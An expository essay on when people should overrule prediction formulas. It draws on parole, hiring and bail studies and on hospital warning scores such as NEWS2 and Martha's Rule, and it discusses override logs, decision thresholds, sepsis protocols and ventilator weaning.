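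People may also beat a formula at predicting one outcome and lose to it at predicting another. In a study of parole in Illinois published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted the factors in each prisoner's favour. When his method predicted success on parole, it was right 76% of the time, while two prison psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time. When it predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, and the psychiatrists only 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists also left doubtful cases undecided, which made their task easier. These results would have given a parole board some reason to listen to a psychiatrist who was more hopeful than the count, but very little reason to listen to one who was less hopeful.

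### The broken leg

Meehl accepted overriding a formula when we learn a rare fact that it leaves out and that clearly changes the prediction. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and we then learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but it would be absurd to rely on it here. Grove and Meehl took this problem seriously. Each such fact is rare, but there are many of them, and together they might affect a sizeable share of cases.

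They nevertheless expected people to find far too many broken legs. A real broken leg is convincing because anyone can check that it is in a cast, and everyone knows how a hip cast restricts movement. A parole board that believes a prisoner has had a change of heart cannot be sure that he has, or that it will keep him out of trouble. People also tend to remember the times they corrected the formula's mistakes and forget the times they spoiled a correct answer.

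Grove and Meehl thought the existing studies already showed that experts tend to be wrong when they overrule a formula. An expert and a formula are equally accurate when they agree, so experts who were right in most disagreements would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they are not. For predictions with two possible answers, this reasoning holds in studies where the formula was more accurate. But nearly half the studies were ties, in which the experts must have been right in about half of the disagreements.

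The argument also treats all disagreements alike. Grove and Meehl conceded that many of them may have nothing to do with special facts. The expert may just be giving the wrong weight to facts the formula already includes, or weighing them differently from one day to the next. These ordinary errors could swamp a smaller number of good overrides.

Imagine a doctor who overrules an 80% accurate score in 10% of cases. One case in every hundred is a real broken-leg case, and she is right about 95% of those. In another nine she only has a different impression, and is right 40% of the time. The broken-leg cases add 0.9 percentage points to her accuracy and the impressions subtract 1.8, leaving it at 79.1%. Banning overrides would bring it back to 80%, but allowing them only in broken-leg cases would raise it to 80.9%. Grove and Meehl similarly suggested teaching experts to overrule the formula only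 in clear-cut cases. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

### Managers who hired against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied overrides in 15 firms that were filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. About 48% of applicants were green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers were supposed to consider the colour but could hire whomever they preferred. After testing began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

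The main outcome was how long workers stayed, which mattered to the firms because they paid for several weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. The test provided useful information. Workers stayed substantially longer at locations that had introduced it. Among those who had already left, workers rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

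Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or hired a red one while a yellow or green one did. If managers made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better staff. Instead, their staff left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the mix of colours among the applicants. The managers might have been accepting shorter stays in return for faster work, but the researchers found no sign of this in their data on output per hour, which covered about a quarter of the people hired.

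The firms did not assign exceptions at random, and the data do not include job offers. If every green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the study would count that as an exception even though the manager had not chosen to make one. An unpleasant workplace might also both put off green applicants and lose its staff quickly, which would make its manager look like a bad judge of people. The pattern remained after the researchers tried to limit such problems in several ways. The study is good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, but it does not show which ones, or whether managers should have made any at all.

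### Judges who overruled a risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in one American city between 2016 and 2020. The law required the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again. A points system based on age, criminal record and current charges gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

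Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Comparing the judges' raw misconduct rates would be unfair, because a judge who releases only the safest half of defendants should see less misconduct than one who releases nearly everybody, even if both are equally good at telling who is safe. When release rates are matched, a judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the score will get the same result as the score, however strict or lenient the judge is, so any difference comes from choosing different people to release.

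Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers estimated this using the rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, and their results show roughly how that whole group behaves. For each cut-off, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody in the group. Without this extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

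On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the score and 10% did better. The 90% estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so a large majority of judges almost certainly did worse. The researchers also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing defendants at random, but with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%. The 90% and 10% figures also appear in the abstract of the version that Angelova and colleagues (2025) published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The more detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper.

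A different aim, such as preventing only the worst crimes, does not seem to explain how the judges performed. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The better judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the others do not seem to have sacrificed accuracy for fairness.

#### What the better judges did differently

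Meehl wondered in 1954 whether an expert who beats the formula is skilled or just the luckiest of a mediocre group. Angelova and colleagues could check because they had several years of decisions. They split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and, after adjusting for noise, found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the two halves, which means that much of the difference between judges persisted over time.

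Years of experience, sex, political party and having a law degree did not significantly predict whether a judge was in the better group. The only characteristic that did was having worked in law enforcement, which made a judge about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. The better judges overruled the score no less often than the others, so capping each judge's overrides would have restricted the good judges as much as the bad.

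Both groups used the information in the score similarly but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though these facts were of little use in predicting risk. They were also more willing to release defendants for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, even though these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money problems, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

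The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were more likely to release people on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment keeps defendants out of trouble, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting who is dangerous.

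### When experience deserves more trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied skilled professionals who make good decisions quickly. In 2009 they tried to work out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that we should judge an expert's intuition by whether the environment is regular enough to be predictable and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Learning them requires feedback that is prompt and clear enough to learn from. They did not include the expert's confidence as a criterion. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a wide consensus since the 1990s that intuitive expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

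The decision-makers in both field studies got poor feedback on their choices. The hiring managers were mostly recruiters who did not supervise the people they hired, and they could not see how rejected applicants would have done. When a defendant was arrested again, the case generally went to a different judge from the one who had released him. A judge who detained someone harmless had no way to discover the mistake.

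The judges also had little to observe. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which the defendant attended by video link. They are therefore a poor guide to how well a mother can judge a daughter she has watched for two years, or a nurse a patient she has been with all night. Nurses often find out within hours whether a feverish child has improved, but they rarely see a collapse, so they have much less chance to learn its early signs. Their intuition may therefore deserve trust about whether a feverish child is improving but not about whether a patient is about to collapse.

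Evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues mention a study that found no measurable justification for most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. They also mention a study that found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions help decide whom to trust before there is a track record, but they do not replace a track record. The bail judges all had the same poor feedback, yet about a tenth of them beat the score.

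All this research is also limited to predictions. Counsellors, recruiters and judges were guessing what somebody would do later. An accountant who finds that an invoice differs from the amount in the company's books is not guessing, so the result that 90% of judges do worse than an algorithm does not apply to her. Her finding is closer to the broken leg, because anyone can check it and nobody disputes what it means. She starts predicting when she says that the model will also get next month's invoices wrong, or that the company should stop using it. Assessing those claims requires the arithmetic of failures from the previous check, and her record on similar claims is relevant.

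### How to keep a log of overrides

Grove and Meehl pointed out that checking a prediction method takes little more than someone to tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. The same is true of overrides, provided that people write down their reasons before they know the outcome. For each override, the log should record:

- who decided, and when
- what the score recommended and what the person did instead
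- the main reason, chosen from a short list, and the particular fact behind it
- whether a colleague could check that fact
- what result would show that the override was right, and when to look for it

The log should also count the cases in which each person followed the score, to show how often they overrule it. Reviewing cases where the score was wrong and nobody objected can also show whether everyone missed a decisive fact on file that the score didn't include.

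#### Finding out who was right

An override often hides the outcome that would have tested it, as detention did for the bail judges. If a programmer holds back code that passed its tests, nobody learns whether it would have failed in use. The company could run the code in a copy of its system, or ask experts to assess it without telling them about the override. Where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, it could also follow the score in a random tenth of the disputed cases and see what happens. A hospital should not withhold a review from a child to test a parent's judgement. It can instead record whether the review found something that needed treatment, though this is a weaker test, since worried doctors may treat a child who would have recovered anyway.

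Someone other than the person who overruled the score should decide whether the override was right, using the result written down in advance. Otherwise, people will be tempted to assume the override prevented a disaster whenever nothing bad happens.

#### Scoring by person

If a wrong override does as much harm as a right one does good, a person's total is the number of right overrides minus the number of wrong ones. Otherwise, each override should count in proportion to the good or harm it did. Overrides in each direction should have separate totals, because someone may be good at spotting danger that the score misses but bad at recognising its false alarms.

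It is hard to judge reviewers from a small number of overrides. If a reviewer was right in 14 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If 20 reviewers each decided 20 overrides by tossing a coin, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them would do this well. It takes about 200 overrides to tell reliably whether a person is right 60% of the time or only half the time. The bail judges averaged about 110 each, and even using all their other decisions as well, the researchers found the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rank most of them.

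A simple correction is to start every reviewer with an average record. If reviewers as a group are right in 49% of their overrides, the company can add 20 imaginary overrides at that rate to each reviewer's record. The reviewer who was right in 14 of 20 then has an estimated rate of (14 + 9.8) ÷ 40, or about 60%, instead of 70%. The company should then check whether the reviewers with the best results in one half of the year also do well in the other. If they don't, it should give the average more weight.

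#### Scoring by reason

Reasons are easier to judge than people, because everybody's overrides count towards the same totals. Suppose the 20 reviewers made 400 overrides between them, each time holding back code that had passed its tests:

| Main reason | Overrides | Right | Share right | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named line of code deletes data | 40 | 36 | 90% | +32 |
| It breaks a feature that the tests don't cover | 120 | 72 | 60% | +24 |
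| It doesn't look right | 150 | 60 | 40% | −30 |
| A similar change went wrong recently | 90 | 27 | 30% | −36 |
| **All** | **400** | **195** | **49%** | **−10** |

Overrides for the first two reasons are valuable, but the losses from the other two make overrides slightly harmful overall. The company should let any reviewer hold back code for the first two reasons. For the other two, it could ask for a second opinion or let only reviewers with a long, good record act alone. If releasing bad code does much more harm than a delay, even the 30% may be high enough to justify an override.

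Once staff learn which reasons are accepted, some will use them for every objection, which is another example of Goodhart's law. This is why each log entry should include a fact that somebody else can check. A manager should check a random sample of these facts, including some from overrides that turned out well.

Pressuring people to decide well is no substitute for measuring how well they decide. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, bail judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual habits. Misconduct hardly changed. Staff who expect trouble over every wrong override may likewise stop overriding the score, even when they would be right, so a manager should judge their overrides by the overall results and leave single mistakes alone unless they were reckless.

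When a reason for overruling the score keeps proving right, the organisation should try adding it to the score. Grove and Meehl recommended this for the kinds of facts clinicians say they used when they beat a formula. The software company could write an automated test for code that deletes data, so that its reviewers would no longer need to catch it by eye.

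## Choosing the form of the rule, with hospital warning scores as the example

An organisation that keeps a log of overrides knows roughly how often its staff are right when they disagree with the score. It still has to decide what a disagreement should lead to. On a hospital ward, four common forms of rule would work like this:

| Form of rule | Low score, worried nurse | High score, calm nurse |
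|---|---|---|
| The score binds | Nobody acts | The team acts |
| The score is a default | The team acts if the nurse gives a good reason | The team stands down if the nurse gives a good reason |
| One-way override | The team acts | The team acts |
| Either signal forces a review | Another clinician looks and decides | Another clinician looks and decides |

A binding score treats similar cases alike and leaves no room for argument. It suits decisions where people have a poor record of overruling the score, as most of the bail judges did. But a binding formula can't account for facts it leaves out, so it would still predict that the professor in the hip cast will go to the cinema.

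If staff must follow the score unless they write down a reason to override it, they can still act on a decisive fact that the score leaves out. The written reasons also help show which kinds of override work, but only if somebody reads them. If nobody does, staff may write "clinical judgement" every time and treat the score as a suggestion.

A one-way override protects against the more harmful mistake. But because either the nurse or the score can trigger an alarm and neither can cancel one, every new reason for concern adds false alarms.

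With a forced review, nobody has to know in advance whether the score or the nurse is more reliable. A mistaken or dishonest observer also does less damage, because she can only trigger a second look. The review takes up the reviewer's time, and it does little good if the reviewer doesn't feel free to contradict the team.

### How likely a problem must be before you act

Let *p* be the probability that a patient is really deteriorating, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the team acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

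(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and if the two are equally bad, it is 50%. This is the break-even formula for overrides, applied to any decision to act. *M* covers only the harm that prompt action would have prevented, so it excludes deaths that no treatment could have averted.

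Each action has its own threshold. Asking a nurse to look at a patient takes little time, so a 2% chance of a problem may justify it. Moving the patient to intensive care uses a scarce bed and should need a higher probability.

### Which form the threshold favours

Suppose a hospital has checked 1,000 patients and recorded both the score and the nurse's opinion every time. The numbers are invented:

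| Score | Nurse | Patients | Really deteriorating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Worried | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| High | Calm | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Low | Worried | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Low | Calm | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |

With a threshold of 4.8%, the team should act on the first three rows. The best rule is therefore a one-way override towards caution, where either a high score or a worried nurse is enough reason to act. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 9.1%. That is above the 8% for a high score with a calm nurse but below the 10% for a low score with a worried one, so the team should follow the nurse whenever the two disagree. If a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold is 16.7%, and the team should act only when the score is high and the nurse is worried.

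The total costs confirm this. They count each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20, 10 or 5:

| The team acts when | False alarms | Misses | Cost (miss = 20) | Cost (miss = 10) | Cost (miss = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is high | 116 | 10 | 316 | 216 | 166 |
| The nurse is worried | 78 | 12 | 318 | **198** | 138 |
| Either is true | 170 | 4 | **250** | 210 | 190 |
| Both are true | 24 | 18 | 384 | 204 | **114** |

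The nurse and the score are equally accurate in all three columns, and only the harm from a miss changes. Two people who agree on all the evidence can therefore want different rules, and they should argue about how bad each kind of error is. A binding score is never the best rule here. It would be if the risk were above the threshold for patients with a high score and a calm nurse, and below it for patients with a low score and a worried nurse.

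A review makes sense when the share in a disputed row is unknown or close to the threshold. A default makes sense when a row mixes cases that people can tell apart. For example, if ten of the 100 high-scoring patients with calm nurses have a lifelong condition that explains the reading, and none of them is deteriorating, the nurse should be able to call off the team for those ten.

Few hospitals could fill in this table today. Alder Hey could not, because it has no record of parents' concern at the lowest scores.

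### Why keep a signal that is often wrong

The economist Bengt Holmström gave the classic argument for keeping a weak signal in a 1979 paper on employment contracts. An employer cannot see how hard a manager works, and profit is an imperfect guide because it also depends on luck. Holmström asked when the manager's pay should depend on a second signal as well, such as the profits of rival firms. His answer, the *informativeness principle*, is that the second signal is worth using whenever it reveals something about effort that profit does not already reveal, however noisy it may be. If *x* is profit, *y* the second signal and *e* effort, the employer can ignore *y* only if the probability of seeing both signals splits into two parts:

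f(x, y | e) = g(x, y) × h(x | e)

The effort *e* appears only alongside *x*, so once the employer knows the profit, *y* adds nothing.

The comparison with pay contracts is loose, because a ward makes decisions about patients, but a similar condition applies. A hospital can ignore parents' concern only if, among children with the same score, those with concerned parents deteriorate no more often than the others. The fact that most concerned parents are wrong is not enough to justify ignoring them.

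An informative signal can be useless for a particular decision if it never moves the probability across the threshold. With a threshold of 4.8%, the Australian carers' answers could change what the staff should do, because the rate of intensive care was above the threshold when carers were concerned (6.9%) and below it when they were not (1.8%). The Finnish parents' answers could not change the decision, because even the children of unworried parents were severely ill far more often than 4.8% of the time. A doctor should therefore examine every child, whatever the parent says.

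Holmström's result assumes that the employer knows how the signal behaves and that nobody can tamper with it. On a ward, people may have reasons to distort what they report. A team that is short of beds has a motive to find its patients well, whereas few people gain from declaring a well patient ill, which is a reason to give reports of reassurance less power than reports of concern. Reports can also be biased when people are honest. The weaker bail judges became stricter with unrelated defendants after hearing about a violent crime, and a nurse who has just seen a child collapse may overestimate the danger to other patients for a week. An organisation can keep using such reports and limit the harm they do by restricting which actions they can trigger.

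### NEWS2, the score for adults

The Royal College of Physicians published NEWS2, the second version of its National Early Warning Score, in 2017. Most hospitals and ambulance services in England use it for patients aged 16 or over. Staff take six readings, note whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen, and add up the points:

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
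| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

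Suppose a man with a chest infection takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and has an oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen (1), a blood pressure of 118 (0), a pulse of 96 (1) and a temperature of 38.4 °C (1). He is alert (0), so his total is 5.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for England. NICE's *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025), also known as NG253, uses the score to set the risk of severe illness or death from sepsis, and the risk then determines how fast staff should act:

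| NEWS2 score | Risk | Longest wait for antibiotics | Next score due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | High | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 5 or 6 | Moderate | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 to 4 | Low | 6 hours | 4 to 6 hours |
| 0 | Very low | No fixed limit | Routine |

The man is at moderate risk, so a doctor can spend up to three hours looking for the source of the infection before choosing an antibiotic.

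Staff can raise his risk level based on what they see. NICE asks them to consider a higher level if his skin looks mottled or ashen, if his skin, lips or tongue turn blue, or if he has a rash that doesn't fade under pressure. They should do the same if he has got worse or has not improved since an earlier score or treatment. If a doctor then puts him at high risk, he should get antibiotics within the hour.

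A single reading that scores 3 points triggers a stricter response. A woman with an infection who is newly confused, but whose other readings are normal, has a total score of only 3, which is low risk, yet she must have a high-priority review by a clinician trained in acute illness. If the infection is the likely cause of the confusion, the clinician must raise her risk by at least one level, according to the flow chart in NICE's *Suspected sepsis* (2025).

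The guideline therefore combines several forms of rule. It classes a patient with an infection and a score of 7 as high risk, whatever the staff think. It lets staff raise the risk level, but not lower it, when there is a worrying sign, and it requires a review after an extreme reading.

#### Can observation lower the risk?

The flow chart has no step that lowers a patient's risk level. If a patient scores 5 and a long-standing condition explains 3 of those points, the remaining 2 would mean low risk, but NICE still tells doctors to manage the patient as moderate risk.

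The guideline still allows staff to use their judgement. They should interpret the score in light of the patient's underlying health, and NICE's *Rationale and impact* acknowledges that the score is less accurate for people with spinal injuries or heart or lung disease. A doctor assessing a high-risk patient should also consider diagnoses other than sepsis, and may conclude that there is no infection to treat. The guideline is not mandatory, so a doctor can depart from it for a good reason.

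NEWS2 also lets a doctor adjust the scoring for some people with chronic lung disease, who have a low target for oxygen. The doctor can put them on a second oxygen scale, on which a saturation of 88% scores 0 points instead of 3. This prevents repeated false alarms like those a child with a heart defect sets off on the children's chart. The doctor makes and records the decision in advance, so a tired nurse doesn't have to decide at night whether to ignore an alarm.

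For everyone else, the risk level falls when the score falls. High-risk patients are rescored every 30 minutes, so a false alarm can be corrected quickly, though the patient may already have received an unnecessary dose of antibiotics.

The evidence is better for the bands than for the overrides. The committee had studies linking a score of 5 or more to intensive care and death, but it based the rule about a single 3-point reading on clinical experience. The medical royal colleges' statement on sepsis does not support escalating every such case automatically.

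Some patients with dark skin may also get less protection from both parts of the rule. Pulse oximeters can read too high on dark skin, which makes the score falsely low. The committee warns that mottling, the sign that ought to correct such a score, needs cautious interpretation on brown or black skin.

NICE may change these details soon. In June 2026 it consulted on *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2026), a draft that is due to update the guideline.

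### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. Her family had raised concerns about her condition, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Besides the phone line for urgent reviews, Martha's Rule requires staff to ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse.

This and the early warning score form a rule in which either signal makes a review mandatory. The call doesn't entitle anyone to a particular test or treatment.

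NHS England counted 16,160 calls between September 2024 and May 2026, of which 4,986 (31%) concerned acute deterioration. Of these, 664 led to a transfer of care and 2,301 to some other change in treatment. The total had reached 19,177 calls by July 2026, with similar proportions, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026).

Do callers clear the threshold of 4.8%? It depends on what counts as a real problem. Transfers followed 4.1% of all calls, which falls just short, but a transfer or other change in treatment followed 18.3%, which is well above it. We can also turn the formula round and ask how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for the reviews to be worthwhile. The answer is (1 − p) ÷ p:

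| What counts as a real problem | Share of all calls | A miss must cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive or high-dependency care (to March 2026) | 1.5% | 66 times a false alarm |
| Any transfer of care (to May 2026) | 4.1% | 23 times |
| Any transfer or change in treatment (to May 2026) | 18.3% | 4.5 times |

The first row comes from NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), which shows that only 200 of the 574 transfers recorded by then were to intensive or high-dependency care. At least 203 were referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward. The strictest definition probably leaves out too much, because a patient who gets the right antibiotic in time may never need intensive care. The loosest definition is too broad, since it includes hundreds of calls that led to a scan or blood test that may have found nothing.

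False alarms also create little work at present. In March 2026, the 216 hospital sites that reported data received an average of five or six calls each, in a health service that admits about 1.5 million patients a month. By May 2026, 4,208 of the calls that did not concern deterioration had still done some good by dealing with other clinical problems, such as delayed medicines or tests. I therefore expect the reviews to be worthwhile even if a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

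 The case would weaken if calls became so frequent that review teams responded more slowly.

Among these callers, the score still helps predict transfers. From June 2025 to March 2026, 21% of deterioration calls led to a transfer when the score would have triggered escalation by itself, compared with 14% when it would not. The 14% figure covers only calls that had already been through a review and leaves out those that turned out to be about something else, so a hospital should not take it as the chance that a low-scoring patient with a worried family needs a transfer.

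By March 2026, 60% of staff calls concerned deterioration, compared with 29% of family calls and 20% of patient calls. But families made so many more calls that they still accounted for about two-thirds of the deterioration cases, so a hospital that acted only on staff calls would miss most of those cases.

#### What the call data cannot show

NHS England writes that early evidence suggests the rule is saving lives. The call data cannot show this because they have no comparison group. The ward team might have changed the treatment an hour later without a call, and some of the changes may have made no difference to the patient. The data also cover only cases in which somebody called. NHS England asks readers to be cautious and not to use the figures to compare escalation tools statistically.

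*Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), an interim evaluation by the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, combined case studies of three hospital trusts with a public survey and a review of earlier research. According to NHS England, patients, families and staff felt the rule gave them more of a voice. But hospitals used the daily question inconsistently, and callers did not always learn what their call led to. The researchers also found barriers for people who are isolated, have cognitive impairments or face language difficulties. These patients may need the rule most, and a phone line does little for someone who has no visitors and cannot make the call. The daily question could help them if staff asked it reliably.

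The evaluation studied how hospitals introduced Martha's Rule, so it could not measure whether fewer patients died. A three-year study of all 221 hospital sites will look at deaths, intensive care admissions and costs. NIHR PSRC Network's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* describes the question of whether the rule affects patients' deterioration as unanswered.

The health service is adopting Martha's Rule before this question is answered. Its standard contract requires hospital trusts to have the rule in place by the end of March 2027. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) announces its extension to every emergency department by March 2028, after a pilot in seven trusts that received 69 calls. Adopting the rule this early is defensible because a review uses few resources and can prevent a death, but it would be harder to defend if the rule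 let callers demand a treatment.

### Turning nurses' worry into a score

A hospital can include nurses' worry in the score instead of choosing between the two. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check more often than the schedule requires, take readings at odd hours and add comments to the chart. The CONCERN system, developed by Sarah Rossetti and colleagues in the United States, looks for these patterns in electronic records and shows the team a risk level for each patient. Because it relies on when and how often nurses make entries, it can pick up worry before the readings become abnormal.

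In a year-long trial reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care, and followed more than 60,000 hospital stays. At any given time, patients in the CONCERN units had about a 36% lower risk of death, after statistical adjustment. They also had a 25% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. These transfers may be how the system saved lives, since patients have to reach intensive care in time to benefit from it, but counting them as failures would have made the system look harmful.

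This is much stronger evidence than the Martha's Rule data because it has a randomised comparison and counts deaths. The effect is surprisingly large for a warning display, given that the EPOCH trial found no significant difference in deaths with a children's warning score. The researchers randomised units rather than individual patients, and staff knew which units had the system. Another trial in other hospitals would show whether the effect is that large.

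The method depends on nurses charting more when they are worried, which they do because it helps them look after the patient. If they learn that extra entries raise the risk level, some will make entries to summon a doctor, and if managers discourage unscheduled checks, worried nurses will make fewer extra entries. Automatic monitors that record readings without a nurse would also remove much of this information. A hospital would therefore need to keep checking CONCERN against outcomes, like any other score.

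### A strict protocol that works: taking patients off ventilators

Patients who stay on a ventilator longer than necessary are at greater risk of pneumonia and other complications, but those who come off too early may have to go back on. Doctors traditionally used their own judgment to decide when to take a patient off. Under a weaning protocol, nurses or respiratory therapists check every patient daily against a checklist, which may include oxygen levels, a good cough and no need for drugs to support blood pressure. A patient who passes then tries breathing without help.

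Wesley Ely and colleagues tested this on 300 patients in a trial published in 1996. In the protocol group, staff did the daily check and breathing test, and told the doctor when a patient passed. These patients spent a median of 4.5 days on the ventilator, compared with 6 days for the others, and had fewer complications. In 2014, Bronagh Blackwood and colleagues combined 17 trials in a Cochrane review and found that protocols shortened time on a ventilator by 26% on average (confidence interval 13% to 37%). They found no clear difference in deaths.

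The protocol probably works because doctors tend to err toward keeping patients on the ventilator too long. A busy doctor can leave the ventilator on for another day, and she never sees how the patient would have done without it. The test also closely resembles the outcome it predicts, because it shows whether the patient can breathe unaided. If he struggles, staff can reconnect him within minutes.

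Even this protocol is not fully binding. In Ely's trial, the doctor still decided whether to remove the breathing tube, but the protocol ensured that the question was asked, which makes it a strict default. The benefit also depends on the existing care and the type of patient. Jerry Krishnan and colleagues found no advantage in 2004 in an intensive care unit with unusually generous medical staffing, where doctors were presumably already asking the question every day. Blackwood and colleagues found little sign of a benefit in neurosurgical units, where a patient may breathe well but be unable to protect their airway.

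### A strict protocol in dispute: the US sepsis measure

Since 2015, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has required hospitals to report whether patients with severe sepsis received a fixed set of tests and treatments on time, a measure called SEP-1. Within three hours, staff must measure lactate (a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Patients with very low blood pressure or very high lactate should also receive 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight. A hospital that misses even one step fails the measure for that patient. In 2023, Medicare decided to make the results count towards hospitals' payments from the 2026 financial year.

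Fluid rules for the same illness can differ widely in strictness. SEP-1's requirement of 30 ml per kilogram comes to 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg. In England, NICE tells doctors to start with a quarter of a litre, reassess the patient after each dose before deciding whether to give more, and get senior advice if a litre has not been enough. Medicare later allowed doctors to give less fluid if they recorded a reason, which moved this part of SEP-1 from a binding rule towards a default.

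Supporters can point to a large 2022 study in which Sean Townsend and colleagues compared similar Medicare patients who did and did not receive the full set of treatments. About 22% of the first group died within 30 days, compared with 27% of the second. But doctors complete the steps most easily when the diagnosis is obvious. They are more likely to miss a deadline when a patient's symptoms are vague, and such patients may also be more likely to die whether or not the deadline is met. Matching patients on their records cannot fully remove that difference.

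Chanu Rhee and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing 114 hospitals before and after Medicare introduced SEP-1. Lactate testing rose, but they found no corresponding fall in deaths. A hospital under pressure to pass can order more tests without getting better at recognising sepsis. In 2025, James Ford and colleagues reviewed the research and found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that SEP-1 reduces deaths.

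Speed may still matter. After New York State required hospitals to follow sepsis protocols, deaths fell faster there than in comparison states, according to a 2019 study by Jeremy Kahn and colleagues. Few doctors would argue for waiting when a patient is in septic shock. The dispute is mainly about less certain cases. The Infectious Diseases Society of America has asked Medicare to limit the measure to septic shock, because the deadline encourages doctors to give strong antibiotics to people who may turn out to have no infection.

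Sepsis lacks most of the features that make weaning suitable for a strict protocol. No quick test shows whether a patient has it, and doctors can err in either direction and cannot take back a dose of antibiotics or two litres of fluid. A sepsis protocol should therefore be strictest for the patients whose diagnosis is clearest.

Medicare could have settled much of the argument by introducing the measure in randomly chosen hospitals a year or two before the rest. England missed a similar chance with Martha's Rule, because the hospitals in the first phase volunteered. An organisation that already plans to introduce a rule in stages can choose the order at random, which gives it a comparison group at almost no extra cost.

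## Audits that pass an organisation that is failing

Audits of whole organisations often have the same weakness as the US sepsis measure, which a hospital can pass without saving more patients. An auditor compares an organisation with a list of requirements, usually by examining records, questioning managers and touring the site. The auditor might confirm that a hospital reviews its deaths, or that a factory has a fire plan. These things are worth checking, but an organisation can have all the required documents and still be dangerous.

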